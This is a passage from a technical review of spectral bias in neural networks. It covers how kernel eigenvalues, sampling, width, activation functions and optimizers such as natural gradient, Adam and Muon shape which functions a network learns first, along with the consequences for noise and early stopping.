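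The estimate also explains the rule of thumb that the three groups become visible with more than 10d² examples. There are about d²/2 quadratic functions, so 10d² examples provide about 20 per function. At that ratio, the quadratic eigenvalues lie between 0.6 and 1.5 times their ideal value in any high dimension.

### Random points on a circle

Sampled waves are exact eigenvectors of the kernel matrix when the points are evenly spaced on a circle, but not when the points are random. Kalvankar measured the effect of random sampling in a 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Both layers and the bias terms are trained, so the ideal eigenvalues are 0.554 for the constant, 0.351 for frequency 1, 0.079 for frequency 2 and 0.0113 for frequency 3. At higher frequencies k, they fall roughly as 1/k². To isolate the effect of sampling, Kalvankar evaluated the infinite-width kernel at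 128 to 32,768 random angles.

For any fixed range of low frequencies, Kalvankar proves that the matrix entries between sampled waves differ from their expected values by order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of sample points. This error is absolute, so it matters far more for small eigenvalues than for large ones. The eigenvalue at frequency 8 is 0.0017. The theorem guarantees an error below 0.001 for all frequencies up to 8, with 95% probability, only when n is at least about 670 million, though the experiments needed far fewer points.

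The expected values include a correction for sample points paired with themselves. These make up n of the n² pairs, and each contributes 1.5, the kernel's value at zero angle, at every frequency. The expected strength of a wave is therefore (1 − 1/n)λ + 1.5/n. With 1,024 points, the correction raises the value for frequency 8 from 0.0017 to 0.0032.

The thesis's measurements suggest that the true eigenvalues do not rise by this much. On frequencies 0 to 8, the sampled matrix's condition number, roughly its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, was 341 with 1,024 points and 326 with 32,768. The ideal ratio is 324, and the corrected formula would give 175. Most of the correction probably comes from chance overlap between a fast wave and the constant or frequency 1, whose eigenvalues are hundreds of times larger. The matrix's true eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they do not have this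 overlap.

With 4,096 points, the modes decayed as predicted over the first 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the higher frequencies followed the prediction at first and then levelled off. Because the sampled waves are only approximate eigenvectors, a mode that has almost vanished still receives small contributions from modes that have not. The curves flattened early with 128 points and followed the prediction longest with 32,768.

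### The order between the training points

These results and Cao and colleagues' theorem on the leading eigenfunctions all concern values at the sample points. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) instead compares whole functions, using the root-mean-square difference over the full input distribution between the residual of a real network and that of an infinitely wide network with unlimited data.

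The networks can be deep, with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero, so time t corresponds to t/η steps. The argument for the bound has four parts.

1. In the ideal case, the part of the residual along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue σ shrinks as e^(−σt).
2. A real network applies a slightly wrong operator, because its sample is finite, its width is finite and its kernel moves. At every moment this adds a small error to the residual, at a rate of at most √ε.
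3. Once there, an error along that eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−σt) too, because further training corrects it like any other part of the residual.
4. Adding up the errors from time 0 to t gives at most √ε (1 − e^(−σt))/σ.

For the k leading eigenfunctions, of which σₖ is the smallest eigenvalue, the squared difference between the real and the ideal residual is therefore at most

((1 − e^(−σₖt))/σₖ)² ε, for all t up to a stopping time T.

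Errors from earlier steps decay quickly in fast modes but accumulate in slow ones. At t = 100, the bound is 16ε if σₖ is 0.25 and about 9,900ε if σₖ is 0.0001. The order of learning is therefore most reliable for the leading modes. Unlike the theorem of Cao and colleagues, this one does not need a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues.

Up to logarithmic factors, n of at least order T²/ε² and a width of at least order T⁴/ε² are enough. For a fixed T, the width can grow in proportion to the number of examples, whereas the theorem of Arora and colleagues requires it to grow at least as the seventh power of that number. But the result with the smaller width requirement gives no guarantee after the stopping time.

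The number of samples n does not have to exceed the number of weights. The sample average must be close to the true average for every residual that training could produce before time T. By then the weights have moved a distance of order √T at most, and over such a distance a wide network is nearly linear in its weights. Moving the weights one unit along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with eigenvalue λ changes the function by √λ, so only directions with a large enough λ can produce noticeably different functions. So n has to be large compared with the number of those directions, which stays bounded as the width grows.

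The random-feature network with 10 inputs has 65 directions in which a unit change alters the function by more than 0.01, and 725 in which it alters the function by more than 0.005, whether the network has ten thousand hidden units or ten million. The effective number of parameters after a given number of steps is counted the same way, except that the threshold depends on training time instead of the desired accuracy. An earlier theorem by Bowman and Montúfar required many more examples than weights.

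The result assumes an activation function with a continuous second derivative, so it covers softplus but not the ReLU. It also assumes that the target is bounded, the network's initial output is zero, and the initial kernel is close to its infinite-width limit. The theorem guarantees a given accuracy on the leading k eigenfunctions when the number of examples is of order σₖ^(−6) and the width is of order σₖ^(−8). Halving the eigenvalue σₖ multiplies these sizes by 64 and 256, respectively. The proof shows that these sizes are sufficient but gives no reason to think they are necessary.

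### Limited width

Kalvankar also studied the effect of width alone, with the whole circle as input. The kernel of an untrained network is an average over its m random units. Its entries between low-frequency waves equal their ideal values on average, with deviations of order 1/√m. The proven bound on these deviations is again much larger than the measured ones. With the thesis's illustrative constant, the bound requires about 4.8 million units to guarantee, with 95% probability, that every entry for frequencies up to 8 is within 0.1 of its ideal value.

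Over 100 random starts, the errors fell steadily as width increased. The eigenfunctions were less stable than the eigenvalues. At high frequencies, an eigenvalue could be almost right while its eigenfunction was far from the corresponding wave.

Closely spaced eigenvalues are a plausible cause. Suppose a random disturbance couples two modes by 0.001. The eigenvalues of the constant and frequency 1 differ by 0.203, so this coupling rotates their eigenfunctions by only 0.3 degrees. The eigenvalues of frequencies 5 and 6 differ by 0.0008, so the same coupling rotates their eigenfunctions by 34 degrees and makes each a mixture of both waves. In the experiments, the low-frequency eigenfunctions were close to their waves even in narrow networks, and the higher-frequency ones needed more units to get close. The exception was frequency 2, which matched its wave more closely than the constant or frequency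 1 did, and Kalvankar does not explain why.

All these results are for a kernel fixed at its initial value. Kalvankar also compared this frozen kernel with real training, in which the kernel changes, at widths from 128 to 1,024 units. The target was a sum of waves of frequency 0 to 6 with decreasing amplitudes. Real training reached a lower loss than the frozen kernel at widths 128 and 256. Its advantage was small at 512, and the frozen kernel did better at 1,024.

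As the kernel moved, its strength at frequencies 0 and 1 increased, by a large factor at width 128. It did not come closer to the waves, and at several higher frequencies it moved away from them. Low frequencies were still fitted first, and the kernel's movement favoured them further.

The original target had larger amplitudes at low frequencies, which might cause this by itself, so Kalvankar repeated the runs with equal amplitudes and with larger amplitudes at high frequencies. The kernel's average strength at low frequencies rose in every case, most for equal amplitudes and least for the original target. Kalvankar treats the link to the lower loss as a correlation. Without testing it, Kalvankar suggests that frequencies 0 and 1 gain most because the bias and the input weights of each unit produce them directly, before the ReLU acts.

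### How many examples a mode needs

Modes that gradient descent learns later also need more examples. The usual rule is that the number of examples needed for a mode grows as 1/λ. The error bound of Arora and colleagues has the same scaling, since its main term for a single mode on the circle is √(1/(nλ)).

The rule comes from a counting argument. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed trace, so at most trace/λ of them can be λ or larger. With trace/λ examples, there are therefore at least as many examples as modes that the network fits at least as fast as the mode with eigenvalue λ. With fewer examples than such modes, some nonzero combinations of the modes are zero at every training input, so the data cannot determine how much of each mode the target contains.

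The rule can overstate how many examples are needed. On a high-dimensional sphere, 1/λ and the number of harmonics of degree k both grow as dᵏ, so the rule gives the right power of d. On the circle, 1/λ grows as k², although there are only 2k + 1 waves of frequency up to k. The bound of Arora and colleagues shows that a number of examples proportional to k² is enough there, but the number of waves alone does not show that this many are necessary.

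### Noise and early stopping

Suppose that each target value is the true function plus independent noise with variance s², and that the network starts at zero. Along every eigenvector of K, the noise then has a mean square of s²/n. Let q = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ be the fraction of a mode that remains unfitted after t steps, and g² the true function's mean square along that mode. The expected squared error at the training inputs, measured against the true function, is the sum over all modes of

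q²g² + (1 − q)² s²/n.

The first term is the part of the true function that the network has not learned, and the second is the noise it has learned. Fitting a mode completely gives a lower error than not fitting it at all if g² is greater than s²/n. Training longer always reduces the first term and increases the second.

For example, after 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, the random-feature network with 10 inputs, 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1 has fitted the 65 leading modes and hardly anything else. The noise then adds 65/10,000 = 0.0065 to the squared error. If the true function lies in those modes, this is a good time to stop. If the network were wide enough to fit every target exactly, further training would eventually make it reproduce all the noise at the training inputs.

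The same calculation applies to wrong labels. Suppose we replace half the labels in a two-class problem, with labels +1 and −1, by coin flips. A quarter of the labels are then wrong. The average label at an input is half the correct one, and the deviation from that average is noise with variance 0.75. After the network fits 65 modes, the noise in its output has a mean square of about 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the halved correct labels. If the correct labels lie in the 65 modes, the network's output has the right sign at almost every input, although it was trained on 2,500 wrong labels.

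Whether correct labels meet the condition has to be checked on data, and the MNIST and CIFAR labels that Arora and colleagues examined in 2019 came close. Bowman and Montúfar also cite 2020 work by Li and colleagues, which uses the fact that only a few eigenvalues are large to show that training is robust to label noise.

### A risk bound without the number of weights

Takeishi and Takeuchi's error bound for the random-feature network with Gaussian inputs relies on leaving out the slow modes. Their estimator uses the minimum description length principle to select the weights that give the shortest combined description of weights and data. It chooses from a grid of candidate weights, whose spacing along each of the D = d(d+3)/2 leading directions is 2√(αs²/(nμᵢ)), where μᵢ is the approximate eigenvalue and the constant α > 1 sets the penalty on long descriptions of the weights. The grid is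 coarser along directions with smaller eigenvalues, because errors in those directions matter less.

If the true output weights have length at most 1 and the network is wide enough, the expected error is at most about

αD(log n + 1)/(2n) + (α/n) Σᵢ (log cᵢ + 1/(cᵢ√n)) + 0.0225 d/s²,

where the sum runs over the D leading directions and cᵢ = √(μᵢ/(αs²)). The error is a Rényi divergence between the true and the estimated distribution of the target. For small errors it is proportional to the mean squared error.

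With d = 10, α = 2, s² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the three terms are 0.066, −0.028 and 0.225. If we described all the weights of a network with 10,000 hidden units in the same way, the first term would be about 10.

The last term dominates the bound, but a loose step in the proof inflates it. The proof treats every neglected coordinate as if it could be off by 2 at the same time. But the estimator sets these coordinates to zero, and the whole weight vector has length at most 1. If the directions are exact eigenvectors, the mean square of the neglected part of the function is therefore at most the largest neglected eigenvalue, 0.00008. The last term would then be half of that instead of 0.225.

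Other limits are more serious. Because the length of the weights is restricted, the class of true functions includes x₁/2 but not x₁. For a true function outside the class, the bound contains an additional term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the closest network, which more data cannot reduce. The estimator also chooses from a grid, which has about 10⁶⁹ points in the example, instead of using gradient descent. Takeishi and Takeuchi note that gradient descent stopped after fitting the D leading directions would behave similarly, but they offer this as an analogy and do not prove a bound.

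### From "simple functions first" to "little overfitting"

People often argue that neural networks overfit little because they learn simple functions first. The conclusion needs five premises, and each can fail separately.

1. Gradient descent fits modes in the order of fixed eigenvalues. This holds in the kernel regime. In narrow networks the eigenvalues change during training, as in the Delft experiments, and the guarantee of Bowman and Montúfar ends at the stopping time.
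2. The leading modes are simple functions. This depends on the inputs. On unevenly spread data, a leading eigenfunction can oscillate quickly where the inputs are dense.
3. The target lies mostly in the leading modes. This is a property of the task, and nothing in the training process ensures it.
4. The noise lies mostly elsewhere. Independent errors spread evenly over all n eigenvectors, so only a small share falls on the leading ones. Systematic errors need not. If a labeller gets every input in one region wrong, the error is a smooth function, and the network learns it as early as it learns the target.
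5. Training stops in time. Gradient descent continues into the slow modes, so someone has to choose when to stop, usually with held-out data.

The third premise fails most clearly when the network fits the target slowly. Suppose the network still has 10 inputs, 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1, but the target is a single degree-4 function such as x₁x₂x₃x₄/‖x‖³, scaled to a mean square of 1. After 2,000 steps the network has fitted the noise in all 65 leading modes but only about 2% of the target's amplitude. The squared error has fallen by less than 3%, so anyone watching the loss curve would probably stop. After 300,000 steps the error would be about 0.07, even though the network would also have fitted much of the noise in the degree-4 modes. The data are sufficient to learn the target, since its mean square in its one mode is 10,000 times that of the noise. But how fast the network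 fits a mode depends only on the mode's eigenvalue, so early stopping discards a strong signal in a slow mode along with the noise.

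## Changing the eigenvalues on purpose: other activations and preconditioning

If the eigenvalues set the order in which a network fits modes, changing the eigenvalues should change the order. Most researchers who have tried this wanted networks to learn fine detail sooner, but their experiments also test the kernel explanation. One training step subtracts ηAAᵀρ from the residual ρ. Replacing the ReLU with another activation changes the derivatives in A, while replacing gradient descent with another training rule keeps A but inserts another matrix into the product AAᵀ.

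### Why ReLU units act as a low-pass filter

The simplest network for this purpose has one input x between −1 and 1 and units max(0, x − bᵢ), whose switching points bᵢ are evenly spaced. Training changes only the output weights. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this network through its Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products ∫ max(0, x − bᵢ) max(0, x − bⱼ) dx. For evenly spread inputs, the Gram matrix is twice the Fisher matrix, so the two have the same eigenvectors.

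Neighbouring ReLUs are almost the same function. The cosine of the angle between the units that switch on at 0 and 0.1 is 0.996. A small change in the output weights can therefore increase both units' contributions together, but can hardly produce a function that varies between the two switching points.

As in the one-dimensional network on the interval from 0 to 1, an eigenfunction u with eigenvalue λ satisfies λu'''' = u. Every unit is zero at x = −1, so u and its slope are zero there, and the second and third derivatives are zero at x = 1. The same equation and end conditions describe a vibrating beam clamped at one end and free at the other, so the beam's known frequencies give the eigenvalues. The first three are 1.294, 0.033 and 0.0042. Later eigenfunctions are close to sine waves, and a wave with f cycles per unit length has an eigenvalue of about 0.0005/f⁴ times the largest.

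These eigenvalues matter even if we skip training and solve for the best output weights directly. Because computers round numbers, standard software discards eigenvalues below a small fraction of the largest one, and each discarded eigenvalue removes one wave from the fit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set this fraction by hand and fitted three targets with 2,000 units and 2,000 samples. Each target is a sum of two waves that contribute equally to its mean square of 1. The table gives the mean squared errors, next to the highest frequency the formula allows.

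| Smallest eigenvalue kept (share of the largest) | Highest frequency kept | Target with 1 and 3 cycles | Target with 3 and 9 cycles | Target with 9 and 27 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 | 0.0009 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 26.5 | 0.0000015 | 0.00002 | 0.47 |

The network acts as a low-pass filter, fitting waves with frequencies below the limit and missing those above it. Each missed wave adds about 0.5 to the error.

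In single precision, where rounding errors have a relative size of about 10⁻⁷, the formula puts the limit near 8 cycles per unit length, or 32 modes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use a stricter threshold that rises with the size of the matrix. They estimate a limit of 24 modes in single precision and 1,351 in double precision, regardless of the network's width. The limit falls quickly as the number of inputs grows, and for 10 inputs they estimate 2 modes per direction in single precision and 5 in double.

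Widening the network therefore stops helping in single precision. With the steep step arctan(25x) as the target, the mean squared error was 0.0001 with 100 units and 0.00014 with 1,000 units. In double precision, the error with 1,000 units was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The filter also blocks noise. In another test, the researchers added noise with variance s² = 1/12 to n = 1,000 samples of a smooth target. The fit's error was 0.0022 with eigenvalues down to 10⁻⁶ of the largest and 0.0095 with eigenvalues down to 10⁻⁹ of the largest. The beam frequencies give 19 and 106 modes for these two cases. If each mode adds s²/n of noise, the noise should contribute 0.0016 and 0.0088, close to the measured errors. Training the output weights with Adam gave an error of about 0.0036, as if the network had fitted about 43 modes.

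Letting the switching points move speeds up the fitting of high frequencies, but the number of steps still grows with frequency. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved that halving the error in mode m takes a number of steps at least proportional to m, assuming that the output weights stay bounded and the switching points start evenly spaced. The lower bound rises to order m² if the network is also very wide and neighbouring output weights stay similar in size. With fixed switching points, the number of steps grows as m⁴.

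### Hat-shaped units

A hat unit outputs zero until its input reaches 0, rises to 1 at input 1, falls back to zero at input 2 and stays there. It is a combination of three ReLUs:

hat(z) = max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 1) + max(0, z − 2).

With evenly spaced switching points and suitably scaled hats, a network of hat units can therefore compute the same functions as a network of ReLUs, but with different weights. For example, a zigzag between −1 and 1 with corners 0.01 apart requires ReLU output weights of ±400, because the slope changes by 400 at every corner, while hats need output weights of only ±1. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so it takes far longer to build the zigzag from ReLUs.

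Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, expressed this in terms of eigenvalues. Let h be the spacing of the switching points. Each hat rises over one spacing and falls over the next, so it overlaps only its two neighbours. The Gram matrix therefore has 2h/3 on the diagonal, h/6 next to it and zeros elsewhere (apart from the last unit). All its eigenvalues lie between h/6 and h, so the largest is at most six times the smallest at any width, whereas for 100 ReLUs the ratio is in the hundreds of millions.

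If the step size is 1 over the largest eigenvalue, each step leaves at most 5/6 of the error in every mode of the hat network, so 50 steps leave at most about 0.01%. Some modes still shrink faster than others, but the difference is too small to notice.

The paper's theorem for ReLUs contains a slip. It gives the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the j-th smallest as about n⁴/j⁴, where n is the number of units. Half of all modes would then be learned at speeds within a factor of about 16 of the fastest. The calculation in the paper's appendix shows that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the k-th largest is about k⁴, which agrees with the beam formula.

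Hong and colleagues compared the two kinds of units in 2022, with all weights trainable:

- On the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, with 8,000 hidden units and 201 points, the ReLU network fitted the frequencies in order and the hat network fitted all three at about the same speed. This happened both with Adam and with plain gradient descent on random batches.
- They repeated the ten-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues with six-layer networks. After 80,000 epochs the ReLU network's training loss was about 10⁻³, and some of the fastest waves still had errors above 1%. The hat network's loss was 10⁻²² after 800 epochs.
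- On 2,000 images of two handwritten digits with high-frequency noise in the labels, the hat network had fitted every component by step 200, while the ReLU network was still fitting the fast ones.

These results fit the kernel explanation, but the networks are outside the theorem, which assumes evenly spaced units, fixed hidden weights and hats as narrow as the spacing. Width matters for hats in a way it does not for ReLUs. If densely packed hats, each rising over a length ℓ and falling over the next, cover a line and training changes only the output weights, then the eigenfunctions are waves, by the argument used for the circle. A wave of ω radians per unit length has an eigenvalue proportional to (sin q/q)⁴, where q = ωℓ/2. The eigenvalue is half its maximum at ω = 2/ℓ and never exceeds 0.3% of the maximum beyond ω = 2π/ℓ. Hats therefore remove the bias only up to a frequency that depends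 on their width. Hong and colleagues chose the width to suit the problem, multiplying the hat's input by 100 or 200 in some experiments and starting from larger weights in others, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

They also found that ReLU networks showed a stronger bias with 8,000 units than with 500, and they attribute this to a larger ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. But that ratio grows because a wider network has additional, even slower modes, and the ratio between the eigenvalues at frequencies 1 and 5 hardly depends on width. The difference in bias is more likely caused by hidden weights moving further in narrow networks.

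A network without spectral bias also loses the protection that early stopping gives. When Hong and colleagues added a wave to a smooth two-dimensional target, the ReLU network's error against the clean target fell early in training and then rose as the network fitted the wave. The rise came later for higher-frequency waves. The hat network's error curves were nearly the same for every frequency.

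### Smoother units and larger weights

Smoother units usually strengthen the bias. On an interval, the k-th eigenvalue falls as k⁻² for units that jump from 0 to 1, as k⁻⁴ for ReLUs and as k⁻⁶ for squared ReLUs. For infinitely smooth units such as tanh, it falls exponentially as long as the hidden weights are moderate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fitted a peak about 0.03 wide with ReLU, sine, tanh and two derivatives of tanh, using 512 units and hidden weights between −1 and 1. The ReLU gave the best fit, both by direct solution and after training with Adam.

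A common remedy is to replace the ReLU with a unit that lets the network represent higher frequencies, and *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (2025) lists sine, Gaussian and sinc units as options. For sine units, the effect depends on the size of the hidden weights. A unit sin(wx + b) is a wave of frequency w, so the starting weights determine which waves the network has available. Hong and colleagues drew their sine network's weights with a standard deviation of 0.8, so at most one or two of its 8,000 units should start at frequency 3 or above, and none at 5. That network learned low frequencies first. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues drew the weights of their 512 units from between −256 and 256, sine and tanh units fitted the narrow peak well. Tripling the range made the fit worse, because 512 units were too few to cover so many frequencies.

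Strengthening the bias can also be useful. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs functions from theoretical physics using one symmetry condition, the behaviour at one end and a single known value. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the correct ones appear to be unusually smooth. Networks with two or three hidden layers of tanh or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU) approximated them to within a few percent. ReLU networks gave less smooth and less accurate results.

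### Natural gradient

The other approach keeps the network and changes the training rule. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix J = AᵀA. If J has zero eigenvalues, the rule inverts only the nonzero ones. In the kernel regime, its effect on a mode of size c with eigenvalue λ can be derived in three steps.

1. The gradient has size √λ c along the corresponding weight direction. For small λ, gradient descent thus takes a small step.
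2. Multiplying by the inverse of J divides this by λ, so the weights move by ηc/√λ.
3. Moving the weights by one unit in this direction changes the function by √λ, so the mode changes by ηc.

The eigenvalue cancels, so each step multiplies every mode by 1 − η. The table applies this to the earlier example of two modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, again with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Gradient descent: loss left | Natural gradient: each mode left | Natural gradient: loss left |
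|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 45% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Natural gradient has no plateau because it fits all modes at about the same rate. In the random-feature network with 10 Gaussian inputs, it multiplies the gradient by 0.6 along the direction for ‖x‖, 4 along the directions for the coordinates, 72 along the quadratic directions and about 12,000 along the degree-4 directions. All these modes then have a time constant of about 5 steps, compared with 61,000 for degree 4 under gradient descent. J is constant in this network, so the inverse needs to be computed only once.

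Natural gradient fits noise as fast as it fits the target. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1, gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps fitted the noise in only 65 modes. If the network is wide enough to fit any labels, natural gradient fits all 10,000 modes at the same pace, so no stopping time can separate the target from the noise. For a true function of mean square 1, the error when a fraction q of each mode remains unfitted is q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 0.5.

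### Choosing the spectrum

A rule between these two extremes speeds up only chosen modes. Geifman, Barzilai and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, multiply the vector of residuals by an n × n matrix S before computing the weight update. The residual after a step is then (I − ηKS)ρ instead of (I − ηK)ρ. S has the same eigenvectors as the kernel matrix K, so KS also has these eigenvectors, but the user chooses its eigenvalues. Setting S to the inverse of K makes all eigenvalues equal and reproduces natural gradient. In a wide network, S is much smaller than the Fisher matrix because it has one row and column per example rather than one per weight.

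Their method computes only the k leading eigenvalues and lowers them to the value of the next one. This slows the fast modes at a given step size, but it allows a much larger step size. In the random-feature example with 10 inputs, lowering the 11 largest eigenvalues to 0.0138, the eigenvalue of the quadratic modes, would raise the largest stable step size from about 1.2 to 145. With a step size of 70, a single step leaves 3% of the error in each of the 65 leading modes and 99.4% in each degree-4 mode. With unlimited data, this gives most of the speed of natural gradient while leaving the slow modes, and the noise in them, almost unchanged.

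Training to the end with the preconditioner S gives the same function as training without it. Every update, with or without S, changes the weights by a combination of the examples' gradients. In a linear model with an invertible K, only one combination of those gradients fits all the training targets, so both methods reach it. Geifmann and colleagues proved this for the linear model and showed that a wide enough network stays close to that model. S therefore changes the order of learning, which affects generalization only if training stops early.

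The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not cover the ReLU. In the experiments, fully connected networks learned a single wave sin kφ from evenly distributed inputs on a circle. Without the preconditioner, the number of training steps grew roughly as k² and soon reached the maximum the researchers allowed. With S set to the inverse of K, the number of steps was nearly the same for all frequencies. A fixed S, computed once from the infinite-width kernel, worked even better than one computed from the network's current kernel. The method is hard to apply to large datasets because K has 10¹² entries for a million examples.

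### Preconditioned gradient descent outside the kernel regime

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) compared gradient descent with Gauss–Newton and Levenberg–Marquardt in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*. For squared loss, Gauss–Newton is natural gradient descent. Levenberg–Marquardt adds a constant μ to every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix before inverting it, so the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks at a rate proportional to λ/(λ + μ) instead of λ. For the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, μ = 0.01 gives rates of 0.99 and 0.5, and μ = 0.1 gives 0.91 and 0.09. Modes with eigenvalues far below μ remain slow, so μ limits how much noise the network fits early.

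In one experiment, a small network with hidden width 80 learned a sum of three waves from 100 points. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at the same exponential rate. With Levenberg–Marquardt, the rates were between those of gradient descent and Gauss–Newton, and came closer to Gauss–Newton as μ fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The advantage ended when the network left the kernel regime.

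The other experiments concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. Preconditioning shortened this delay in each case, but final accuracy on new data was often lower. A transformer trained on modular addition reached 45% on new data with a variant of Gauss–Newton and 100% with Adam. On handwritten digits, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, matched the accuracy of AdamW alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that preconditioning quickly fits whatever the network can fit near its starting weights but tends to keep the weights there. In the kernel regime, preconditioning doesn't change the final function, so the lower accuracy must come from how the kernel changes, or fails to change, during training.

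### Adam and Muon

Adam is also a preconditioner, because it divides the step for each weight by the recent root-mean-square size of that weight's gradient. This puts a diagonal matrix P between A and Aᵀ, so the order of learning depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel APAᵀ. Ainslie and colleagues write that, for their models, this kernel depends on the architecture, the data and the optimizer.

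In a random-feature network, all hidden units are statistically alike, so their gradients have similar sizes and the matrix P should have little effect on the order in which modes are fitted. It should change the timing, though, because Adam keeps its steps at roughly the same length when the gradient becomes small. Fitting a mode requires moving the weights a distance proportional to 1/√λ, so fitting times should grow roughly as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. This rough estimate agrees with the experiments of Hong and colleagues, in which ReLU networks trained with Adam still learned low frequencies first.

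Adam can change what a two-layer ReLU network learns if the hidden weights move far during training. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained such networks without bias terms to separate two classes of points in the plane. One class formed a cluster at (−0.375, 0), and the other formed two clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and depends on both coordinates. With 100 hidden units, gradient descent learned a straight boundary that depended only on the first coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one.

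They proved both outcomes in a simplified setting with unlimited data and a linear loss, using a memoryless version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Every hidden weight then takes a step of the same size, so the weaker second coordinate counts as much as the first. In gradient descent, the larger gradient entry dominates and gradually turns all hidden weight vectors towards the first axis.

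Muon, a newer optimizer, sets all nonzero singular values of the update to each weight matrix to approximately 1. In a random-feature network with one output, the trainable weights form a single row, so the update has only one singular value. Muon would then change only the length of the step, and the network would still learn the modes in the same order.

When a network has several weight matrices to train, changing the optimizer can reverse the order in which it learns the components of the target. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon on two-layer networks without an activation function. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. The simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed, so the weak ones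 finish first, after a time proportional to √s. For strengths of 1 and 0.01, the weak component takes 100 times as long as the strong one under gradient descent and a tenth as long under the simplified Muon.

They also found that the simplified Muon can generalize worse than gradient descent. In one task, a linear network was trained to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats using only 14 of the 49 pairs. Gradient descent on random batches found a shared solution that also worked for the other 35 pairs, while the simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairs equally well but failed on the rest. Another test used images of handwritten digits with one added pixel that indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

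According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), Muon learns the components in parallel when each step uses all the data, but the noise from small batches smooths its rescaling enough to restore learning one component at a time.

Muon equalizes the singular values of each layer's update, which helps it fit the components of a weight matrix in parallel, but this does not mean that it fits all frequencies in parallel. The kernel's eigenvalues depend on how the hidden units overlap as functions of the input, and Muon does not compute that overlap. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) includes Muon and Adam among the optimizers under which high frequencies lag by orders of magnitude, and it develops a method that uses second derivatives to reduce the lag in networks that store images.

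## Hidden weights that move far: feature learning

The main objection to the kernel account is that networks of ordinary size and scaling change their kernel while they train. A kernel fixed before training cannot depend on the target, and if the inputs are spread evenly, it treats every input direction alike. A network whose hidden weights move can turn them towards the few directions the target depends on, and then fit functions that the starting kernel would learn extremely slowly.

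### What decides whether the hidden weights move

Suppose the output is c Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x), summed over m hidden units, with starting weights of order 1 and inputs of length 1. To change the output by an amount of order 1, each unit has to contribute about 1/m, so each hidden weight vector has to move a distance of about 1/(cm). With c = 1/√m, this distance is about 1/√m, which is small enough to keep a wide network in the kernel regime. With c = 1/m, it is of order 1 at any width, and many units switch on or off during training. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, point out that standard software starts two-layer networks with the 1/√m scaling, and that very wide networks need the 1/m scaling, called the mean-field scaling, to leave the kernel regime.

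Multiplying the output by a constant has the same effect at a fixed width. According to the overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling the output down promotes feature learning, and scaling it up brings training closer to the kernel regime.

The size of the starting weights also affects whether the hidden weights gather along a few directions. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) tracks the effective rank of the hidden weights, roughly the number of directions they use, in a ReLU network with 100 hidden units. With large starting weights, the effective rank stayed at its maximum of 5 after the network had fitted its training data, at around 1,000 epochs. With small starting weights, it fell before epoch 1,000 as the weights gathered along a few directions.

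The relative scale of the two layers also affects how far the hidden weights move. A ReLU unit computes the same function if we multiply its hidden weights by q and divide its output weight by q. This multiplies the derivative with respect to the output weight by q and divides the derivative with respect to the hidden weights by q. The tangent kernel changes from k_out + k_hid, the sum of the two layers' kernels, to q²k_out + k_hid/q². Relative to their own length, the hidden weights now move 1/q² times as far per step. With a small q, they change direction quickly, although the untrained network computes the same function. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites separate lines of earlier work on the effects of the absolute scale, relative scale and rank of the starting weights.

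The relative scale can also determine which units learn. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) constructs networks that start with the same features and predictions and end with the same predictions, but differ in relative scale. At one scale all units share the learned feature, while at another they take on different roles. A unit that learns the target first reduces the error that drives the others, so they adapt less, and its early advantage lasts until training converges.

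### Spectra at small and large learning rates

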